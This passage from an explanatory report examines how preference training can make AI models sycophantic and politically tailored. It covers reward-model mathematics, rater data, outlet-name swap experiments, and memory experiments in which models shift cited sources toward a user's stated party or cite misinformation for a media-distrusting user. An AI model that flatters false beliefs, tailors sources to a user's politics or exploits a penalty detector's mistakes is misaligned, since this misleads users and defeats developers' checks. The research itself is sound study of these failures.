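When β is small, the outcome depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. When β is large, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more. Suppose the model initially agrees half the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of the corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 5. The model would then agree 52% of the time with β = 1 but only 3% of the time with β = 2. Similarly, a few excellent answers citing an uncongenial outlet could outweigh a general dislike of it.

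Shapira and colleagues then relate the rewards to the raters' votes. They pair each agreeing answer with each correction, compute the log-odds ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes exactly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus the mean reward of the corrections. A positive average therefore means training will make agreement more common, at least when β is small.

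Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09.

The Bradley–Terry model often won't fit a politically mixed pool exactly, because no single set of scores can fully describe two groups with opposing tastes. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds when the errors are small. Suppose all the relevant probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, and the reward model's predictions are off by an average of 2 percentage points. The error can then reduce the average gap by at most 0.02 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.125, so a bias of 0.24 in the votes would still leave a positive gap.

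### Testing the theory on factual questions

To measure how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or doubt, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three open reward models trained on human preferences.

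The reward models gave corrections a higher average reward than agreeing answers on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them. The instructions may also have affected the tone of the answers, so some of the difference in reward could be due to an encouraging style.

The researchers next had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less common on the others. This is a fairly weak test of the theory, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. In a separate comparison, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

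### How strongly raters reward agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favor answers that agree with a false belief because those answers seem more supportive of the user, or because the raters hold the same belief. If shared beliefs are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture.

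The human votes themselves show only a mild preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers in three datasets validated the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment used annotators from five countries to study differences in values. The table's last column covers only mistaken claims about morals or relationships. It gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

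| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin on mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases in which the user was right. But even a weak preference in the votes can matter after training. When two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. If the answers differed in no other way, that would imply a reward gap of 0.36, and training with β = 5 would take a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 86% of the time. The real effect could be much smaller, because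 agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, and the researchers didn't train a model on these votes.

They did train a small model on ratings from an AI judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for them. One instruction rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one version of the model with instructions that emphasized it and another with instructions that emphasized its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two versions averaged 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The effect of the bias in the ratings therefore grew as training continued, as the theory predicts. Twenty values chosen at random had effects in both directions,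 so this isn't a general result about AI judges.

Replacing human raters with AI judges could make sycophancy worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges preferred the more sycophantic of two otherwise similar answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models were much closer to people.

Even a mildly sycophantic model can tailor its answers if it has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Chatbots that store past conversations may therefore have enough information to tailor sources even when the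 current question contains no hint of the user's politics.

### A penalty that cancels the bias

To stop training from making a model more sycophantic, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if this is negative

This penalty keeps the model from agreeing more often than it did before training, and it changes the result of ordinary training less than any other method that does so. In the tax example, the penalty on the answer citing the left-leaning outlet would be 0.24, equal to the gap that the votes created. To prevent tailoring, the penalty would be 0.85 on whichever answer cited the user's own side.

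This part of the work is purely mathematical, although Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, which is hard when an answer only implies it. A model in training may also learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

It is harder to decide when to penalize a citation than when to penalize agreement, although citations are easier to detect. The proposal applies to false beliefs, and an outlet can't be false in the way a belief can. The congenial outlet also sometimes has the better article. The penalty preserves the original model's citation pattern too, so a model that cited one side's outlets 90% of the time before training would still do so afterward.

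Developers could also build the reward from a list of named qualities, each with its own weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested such a reward model, fitted to the preferences of an AI model that was following written principles. It reports that sycophancy got a positive weight even though the principles discouraged it. Because the weight was visible, a developer could prevent it from being positive. Developers could do the same for a quality such as "cites an outlet on the user's side", but only if it were on the list.

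### What carries over from agreement to citations

The mathematics applies to any feature that divides answers into two groups, including the outlet they cite. The less certain steps are those that concern people and reward models:

1. **Raters must favor congenial sources when they compare answers.** The experiments on news headlines make this plausible, but the 70% in the tax example is invented.
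2. **The reward model must pick up the preference.** Reward models do learn incidental features. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), raters' choices favored answers containing certain keywords because those answers were also better. The resulting reward model gave the higher score to the answer with the bias in 76.9% of new pairs. Learning that certain outlets appeal to certain raters is a similar task, but nobody appears to have tested it with partisan votes.
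3. **For tailoring, the reward model must also connect the outlet to the user's politics.** This is harder, because it has to learn that the same citation deserves a high reward after one prompt and a low reward after another.
4. **Training must then change which sources the model cites.** The theory predicts this, and experiments have found comparable changes in agreement. But a model can cite only what its search tool finds, and changing the source often means changing the content too.

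The reward model could also exaggerate the raters' preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. But on new pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models gave the higher score to the answer most people had rejected more than half the time, and their scores favored jargon much more than people's choices did. If the same happened with publishers, the gap of 0.24 in the tax example would be an underestimate.

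### Political leanings in existing reward models

Several open reward models have political leanings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics to test three models trained on human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher average scores. The lean was strong on climate change, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored slightly higher, so a model's overall lean would be a poor guide to how it scores answers about taxes.

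Other methods give less clear results. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The best-matching groups were fairly consistent across models. They were people from the South and people with less formal education, neither of which is obviously left-leaning. Adding a description of a target group to the prompt didn't reliably shift the scores toward that group's opinions.

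A reward model can do well on standard tests and still be biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) studied social stereotypes rather than party politics. Among 24 reward models, those with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. Some models had an average bias near zero only because opposite biases cancelled out.

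### Leanings that didn't come from raters

Fulay and colleagues found evidence against the idea that raters cause these leanings. They trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones, on subjects such as science and everyday facts, after removing the little political material they found. These models had no training on human preferences between answers, yet they favored left-leaning political statements in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers could not identify the cause.

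One possible cause is the already trained language model that a reward model is usually built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about love and relationships.

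Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The difference in values between the two shrank early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more, and a third family of models, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. These differences concern values rather than party loyalties, but they show that two developers could collect the same votes and end up with different rewards. A small, carefully balanced set of ratings might do little to correct a lean already present in the starting model.

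The text that models learn from is politically uneven. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from the training data of three families of open models. In the text used for initial training, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between the positions in the training data and the models' positions was 0.88. In one family's model, the correlation was above 0.9 after initial training alone, which suggests that the initial text is an important source of the model's positions. However, a correlation across eight issues can't establish that the text caused them.

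Later training can still add to a model's political lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the data for this stage contained 4.5 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions moved them significantly to the left in all three open model families it tested. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that bias about international conflicts enters after the initial training. But later training uses example answers for the model to imitate as well as ratings, so these findings don't establish that raters caused the change.

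A developer could isolate the raters' contribution by training two reward models from the same language model and on the same pairs of answers, one with Democrats' votes and one with Republicans'. If the two reward models scored a citation to Fox News differently by more than chance would explain, the difference would have to come from the raters. A preference shared by both reward models could come from the original language model or from something that raters in both parties liked.

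## Which publishers AI models favor, and for whom

A reward model's political lean, whatever its cause, affects users only if it carries over to the models they talk to. Researchers have started to test those models directly by swapping the outlet names on news articles and by checking whether a model cites different sources for different users.

### Label swaps with AI models as the readers

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had twelve models choose among news articles about 3,855 events. The articles came from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, center and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, the model read one article of each kind, in shuffled order, and picked the one it would publish based on journalistic standards. The researchers varied what it saw:

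- In one version, it saw only the articles' titles and text.
- In another, it also saw which outlet had published each article.
- In three more, the outlets' names were on the wrong articles. For example, the left-leaning outlet's article carried the right-leaning outlet's name, and vice versa.
- In the last, it saw the correct names and an instruction to ignore its preconceptions about outlets and judge only the articles' quality.

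Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and most of the models favored left-leaning and center outlets. Swapping the names shifted the choices again. Models still chose a right-leaning outlet's article when it appeared under the name of a left-leaning or center outlet. Much of their preference was therefore for the name rather than the text. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the sources that models cite in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*.

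To measure the preference more exactly, Khan and colleagues also wrote pairs of stories with the same meaning and labeled them with different outlets' names. They calculated the percentage of comparisons each outlet won, and the standard deviation of those percentages across outlets. A model with no preference would give every outlet 50%, for a standard deviation of 0. A model that always followed one strict ranking of outlets would produce a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The table gives the results for five of the models, both on this test and on a simpler one in which they compared outlets by name alone, with no stories.

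| Model | Comparing outlets by name | Choosing between stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

Three of these models ranked outlets almost perfectly consistently when given only names, and still had strong preferences when given stories. The smallest models generally had weaker preferences. All twelve were fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are only indirect evidence about the largest current ones.

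A preference for certain outlets can be reasonable. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the paper labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision, which is roughly what a sensible reader would do. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the models' preferences are desirable.

### Why an instruction to be unbiased did little

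Telling the models to ignore preconceptions barely reduced their preference for left-leaning and center outlets, and sometimes increased it. The models could follow other instructions about how to choose. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer in 70% of cases when told to prioritize price, up from 48% without that instruction.

The difference may be that a model can easily compare prices but can't easily separate a name's influence from its judgment of quality. If the model associates an outlet with careful reporting, the name can make the outlet's article seem better sourced. Telling the model to judge only quality would then not remove the name's influence.

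More elaborate prompts may work better. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' judgments leaned toward the known politics of the outlet named on an article. The researchers built a measure of this bias and used a program to search for prompts that reduced it, with some success. Removing the outlet's name is simpler, but the name may be legitimate evidence for the model to use.

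### How a named author changes an AI judge's rating

An author's nationality can also affect how AI models rate a text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0% to 100%. Each model rated every statement ten times, each time with a different description of the author or none, for 192,000 ratings in total.

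When no author was named, the four models agreed with the statements, including those written by other models, more than 90% of the time on average. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered all four models' ratings. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2%. On international relations, ratings fell by 24.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2% for xAI's Grok 2, and only 2.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

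Two extreme cases suggest why. DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should uphold the principle that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 scored a statement in favor of universal public healthcare at 95% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement didn't fit the American system. In both cases, the model gave the statement a lower score because it didn't match the views the model associated with the author's country.

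People sometimes find a story more credible when its politics don't match the outlet's, as *What's in a Label?* reported. AI judges would do the opposite if they treated outlets the way Germani and Spitale's models treated nationalities. They would penalize a Fox News article supporting a tax on the wealthy, even though that article might be especially persuasive to someone skeptical of the tax. Nobody has yet shown that AI judges do this.

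*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also reports that when two sources contradicted each other, models consistently favored governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), AI judges gave average scores of about 4.9 to work labeled as their own and 4.5 to work labeled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. Three of Germani and Spitale's four models instead gave lower ratings to statements labeled as their own, so the direction of this effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

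### Whether models choose different sources for different users

These experiments didn't tell the model anything about the user. Many chatbots now save facts, called memories, from past conversations and add them to later prompts without showing the user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether one such memory could change which sources a model cites.

Hagar asked three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, the model's search tool always returned the same ten articles. Left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets supplied three articles each, and the tenth contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory. The model could open any of them before answering.

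Just before the question, the model received one of nine short memories or none. For example, one memory was that the user was a Republican, and another was that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. The prompt included no instructions for using the memory. Hagar ran every combination of model, question and memory condition ten times, for 3,000 trials, and compared each answer with one the same model gave to the same question without a memory.

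The main measures cover the first three articles cited in each answer. Partisan balance is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles counted. It runs from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). The table gives the average changes across the six models.

| Memory about the user | What Hagar measured | Change | 95% confidence interval |
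|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a named center publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
| Likes a named right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Is a Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
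| Is a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

Naming a publisher had by far the largest effect. When given a memory that the user liked a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna cited that publisher early in 58% of its answers, up from 8%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each did so in 78%, up from 24%. The OpenAI models cited about three of the ten articles. The Anthropic models already cited about seven, so they mostly moved the preferred publisher earlier in the answer. The smallest increase, 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers, could have been due to chance.

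Someone who likes reading Reuters may be glad to get an answer that cites it. The result for Republicans is harder to justify this way, because that memory didn't mention sources. The shift was equivalent to replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. All six models shifted to the right, but only the shifts for GPT-6.1 Sol (+0.24) and GPT-6 Astra (+0.13) were individually statistically significant.

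The shift for Democrats was smaller and not statistically significant, though it was significant when Hagar used the houseplant memory for comparison instead of no memory. Hagar suggests the models had less room to move left because their citations already leaned left without any memory (balances from −0.10 to −0.36). But a model could have reached −1 by citing the three left-leaning articles first, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation. The models may also treat a user with no stated politics much as they treat a Democrat.

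Weaker political hints had no significant effect. Hagar gave models memories that described the user as a college professor, a heavily Democratic occupation, or a real estate broker, a heavily Republican one. On this evidence, models respond to a stated party but don't infer one from the user's job.

### Misinformation for a user who distrusts the media

In the memory about media distrust, the user was also developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms. Either the distrust or the theory could have affected the citations, and Hagar didn't test them separately.

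The increase in citations of misinformation came entirely from the Anthropic models, and mainly from Claude Opus 5.5. It cited the misinformation article in 24% of answers without a memory and 54% with this memory. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 26% to 20%, but neither change was statistically significant. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles.

A citation didn't always mean that the model accepted the claim, because Hagar also counted citations that criticized it. An answer that challenges a false claim might serve a user with a theory about election fraud better than one that leaves it out. The result also depends on the statistical method. When Hagar used a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated increase among the Anthropic models was 6.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 13.8. The effects of naming a publisher stayed large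 under the same method.

### An audit that found almost no effect of ideology

Mochizuki, Noguchi and two colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*. They collected 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with live web search, to questions about the positions of 13 American and Japanese political parties. A profile in the prompt described the user as a knowledgeable progressive, a knowledgeable conservative, or someone neutral who knew nothing about politics.

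To study how easily an attacker could plant false information in an answer, the researchers sorted sources by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there, from the easiest, social media, to the hardest, universities and governments. The user's profile made almost no difference to the mix of source types cited. The association between profile and source type was 0.02 in both countries, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Claude and Gemini cited a slightly different mix depending on whether the user's ideology matched the party in the question, but the researchers considered these effects small and found no consistent effect of ideology overall.

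The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Hagar | Mochizuki and Noguchi |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The same ten articles every time | Live web search |
| Questions | The midterm elections | A named party's position on an issue |
| Information about the user | One sentence just before the question | A profile in the system prompt |
| Classification of sources | Publisher and its political lean | Type of publisher |

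How the audit classifies sources matters most. It counts both CNN and Fox News as media, so a model could have cited only CNN to progressives and only Fox News to conservatives without changing the result. The questions also left less room for tailoring, because a party's own website is an obvious source for its position. In the American answers, GPT-5 took 67% of its citations from the relevant party's website.

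The audit is therefore good evidence that these models didn't send conservatives or progressives to less established types of sources, but it can't rule out the partisan shift that Hagar found. Mochizuki and Noguchi released their questions and answers, so another team could reclassify the cited outlets by political lean to check for that shift. Hagar's results also need testing with live search and with the longer sets of memories that commercial chatbots build up.

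### What could have produced these preferences

None of these experiments shows that human ratings caused the models' preferences. The researchers tested finished models and didn't compare a model before and after training on people's votes. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in initial training | The preference exists before any later training | Run label swaps on the model at that stage |
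| Human ratings | The preference appears or grows when developers train on ratings | Compare the model just before and just after, and compare versions trained on Democrats' and Republicans' votes |
| Following instructions | The model treats facts about the user as requests | Tell the model to use the memory only for tone, or say that it describes someone else |
| Retrieval | The model cites whatever its search tool returns | Give it a balanced set of articles and swap the outlets' names |

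Retrieval can't explain the label-swap results, because Khan and colleagues gave the models the articles. It also can't explain why all six of Hagar's models leaned left when given no memory, since each set had equal numbers of articles from both sides. The two sides' articles may have differed in quality or relevance, though, and Hagar didn't swap their labels.

Older models showed a similar preference even when they were given no articles. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, asked three models to support or refute political claims using articles from ten listed outlets. When ChatGPT and Claude named one of these outlets, it was usually the Washington Post, the New York Times or CNN, although most of Claude's answers named none of the ten. The models also appeared to have invented nearly all the headlines they gave. In everyday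 use, search results can add to the imbalance. For American questions in the audit, the share of Claude's citations that went to a party's own website correlated at 0.64 to 0.80 with the share of such pages in ordinary search results. Retrieval may therefore explain part of the left lean of news citations in Search Arena.

The evidence on initial training is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences ranked outlets similarly, even across companies, and suggest that this is because the companies trained them on much of the same web text. But the companies might also have hired similar raters, which could explain the agreement too. The researchers also searched ten large collections of training text for documents that mentioned both an outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often but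 ranked high. This counts against the idea that models just favor the names they have seen most often beside that phrase. It doesn't rule out initial training, because the search didn't separate documents praising an outlet's standards from those attacking them.

Later training can change these preferences. DeepSeek's and Meta's versions of Llama 3.1 8B started from the same model, but in the story test the standard deviation was 4.1 for DeepSeek's version and 19.0 for Meta's. DeepSeek trained its version on reasoning written by another AI model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings.

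The theory of amplification would predict the tailoring in Hagar's experiment if like-minded raters had rewarded sources that suited their politics. But a model that had only learned to be helpful might also tailor its sources after reading that the user likes Fox News. The memory about being a Republican is a better test, because it doesn't resemble a request about sources. If the tailoring disappeared when the model was instructed to ignore the user's politics, instruction-following would be the more likely explanation. If it persisted, and was larger after training on ratings than before, that would be evidence that raters had contributed.

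### When AI models replace human raters

Developers often use AI models to judge answers because they are cheaper and faster than people. On political questions, this could replace human raters whose biases partly cancel out with an AI judge whose bias has nothing to offset it. In the tax example, a balanced pool of raters split its votes evenly, so answers citing either outlet earned the same reward. If the developer instead used an AI judge that picked the answer citing the left-leaning outlet 70% of the time, training with β = 5 would raise the share of outputs citing that outlet from 50% to about 99%.

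The 70% figure is invented, but the preferences Khan and colleagues found make the problem plausible. Using several AI judges would help only a little if they all favored the same outlets. Telling the judges to ignore the outlets might not help.

An AI judge's average bias can also be a poor guide to how it treats a particular answer. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), AI judges repeatedly scored 90 texts under different file names. The file names had a small effect on average, with judges slightly favoring texts whose file names suggested a human author. The effect on a particular text was often larger, and it varied so much between texts that it partly hid the average effect. The author recommends scrambling any identifying information before the judge sees the text.

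Spitale goes further, saying in a University of Zurich press release that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". Developers who use them as judges anyway can at least test them on the task they will perform, by swapping the publishers' names in the answers they will rate. Asking models which publishers they prefer is not enough, because in experiments by Khan and colleagues, the outlets that a model favored when it compared names often poorly predicted the ones it favored when it had stories to read.

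## Combining ratings from opposing sides

Developers can't remove human raters' political preferences, but they can choose whose ratings to collect and how to combine them. The simplest approach is a balanced pool, in which opposing sides count equally. Developers can also give an answer credit only for approval shared by raters from opposing sides, or train a separate reward model for each side.

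### Balanced ratings of news sites

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans on how much they trusted 60 news sites, including mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published fake news. When Democrats and Republicans were weighted equally, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

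A summary from MIT, *Study shows audience judgments can identify online misinformation* (2019), gives average trust ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 from one of the two surveys. The last column of the table shows the average with the parties weighted equally.

| Type of site | Democrats | Republicans | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
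| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Both parties distrusted the hyperpartisan and fake news sites, so the balanced average put almost every mainstream outlet above all of those sites. Nieman Lab quotes Pennycook and Rand as saying that these low ratings largely explain why laypeople agreed with fact-checkers. The two groups disagreed much more when the comparison covered only mainstream outlets. A balanced pool could help a developer keep fake news sites out of a model's answers, but it offers little help in choosing between CNN and Fox News.

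In 2018, Facebook planned to count ratings of an outlet only from people who knew it. Pennycook and Rand found that this would make the ratings much less accurate. Most people have never heard of a typical fake news site, and Rand explained in the MIT summary that the people who know such a site are mostly those who like it. A developer who ignored raters unfamiliar with a cited publisher would make the same mistake.

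Partisans might also exaggerate their ratings if they know what the ratings are for. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) told half of 984 Americans that the study's results would go to Facebook to help show users more news from trusted sites. This slightly widened the gap between the parties' ratings, but participants distinguished mainstream outlets from misinformation sites just as well.

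### How many raters it takes to match fact-checkers

Reliable outlets sometimes publish false stories, so a developer also needs to know whether raters can judge individual claims. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 articles that Facebook had selected, many because its systems predicted they were misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening sentence.

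The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and at only 0.56 for political articles. Groups of laypeople with equal numbers from each party came close to this with very few members:

- Eight raters who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, which wasn't significantly lower than 0.62.
- Twelve raters who couldn't see the name had a correlation of 0.57.
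- Twenty-two raters who could see it had a correlation of 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' correlation with one another.

For the last result, Allen and colleagues compared the 22 laypeople with the average rating of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's rating. The result therefore doesn't mean that 22 laypeople are better than a professional.

The crowd was less accurate on articles that fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one true article and one that wasn't true, a crowd of 26 raters scored the true one higher about 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous about both, but only about 75% of the time when they had disagreed. Fact-checkers also disagree about many of the claims that partisans argue about.

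Individual Democrats and individuals with more political knowledge agreed with the fact-checkers more often. But a group of 26 Democrats, or of 26 knowledgeable people, did not do significantly better than an ordinary balanced group of 26. A developer can therefore balance the pool of raters without losing much accuracy.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found crowds less reliable. The researchers collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories from sources known for publishing false news, all within 72 hours of publication. The crowd's most common verdict matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, whether the crowd was chosen at random or balanced by ideology. An individual fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for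 combining the ratings reached 68%, on a set of articles where the figure for individual fact-checkers was 69.4%.

The same team suggested three reasons why its results differed from those of Allen and colleagues in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). The team used only articles from low-quality sources. Its articles were also new, whereas many in the other study were months or years old and their facts were well established. Its participants read whole articles instead of headlines. If the age of the articles is the main reason, balanced raters will be least reliable on AI answers about breaking news.

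### Which errors a balanced average removes

Suppose an AI answer deserves a 5 out of 7 for accuracy. The table shows how far different kinds of error would move each party's average rating, and how much error would remain after the developer averaged the two ratings.

| Kind of error | Democrats | Republicans | Error left in the balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mistakes in random directions | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
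| Equal and opposite party bias | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Unequal party bias | +0.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| A mistake that both parties make | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Adding raters reduces only random error. Balancing raters by party removes party bias completely only if the two sides are equally biased on the question being rated, and often they aren't.

Neither method helps with a mistake that both parties make. For example, Democrats and Republicans might both accept a fluent answer with a false statistic. The results from Godel and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes matter, because balancing the crowd by ideology didn't make it perform nearly as well as professionals.

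A developer can also balance existing ratings by weighting them. In a pool of 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans, each Republican's rating would count 2.33 times as much as a Democrat's. This makes the average noisier because it relies heavily on the smaller group's ratings. If ratings vary equally within each party, the weighted pool is as precise as a balanced pool of 84 raters. With 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans, it would be only as precise as a balanced pool of 36.

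### How Community Notes scores cross-party approval

A balanced average can still favor an answer that one side loves and the other hates. Bridging tries to avoid this by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Users write notes about posts they consider misleading, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its bridging score is high enough.

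When the system began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful, so a large enough majority could get a partisan note published. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

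predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall mean | How favorable ratings are in general |
| iᵤ | Rater intercept | How lenient this rater is with every note |
| iₙ | Note intercept | How helpful people find this note, after allowing for the other terms |
| fᵤ × fₙ | Rater factor times note factor | How well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's |

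The model estimates the factors from the ratings, without any data on the raters' politics, and gives similar factors to people who like the same notes. The predicted rating goes up when a rater's factor and a note's factor have the same sign, because their product is positive, and goes down when the signs differ.

Suppose two notes correct a false claim by a Democratic politician. The first mocks the politician, and the second links to official figures without comment. Right-leaning raters have a factor of 1 and left-leaning raters a factor of −1, the overall mean is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient or strict. The formula then fits these average ratings exactly:

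| Note | Right-leaning raters | Left-leaning raters | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks the politician | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Links to official figures | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

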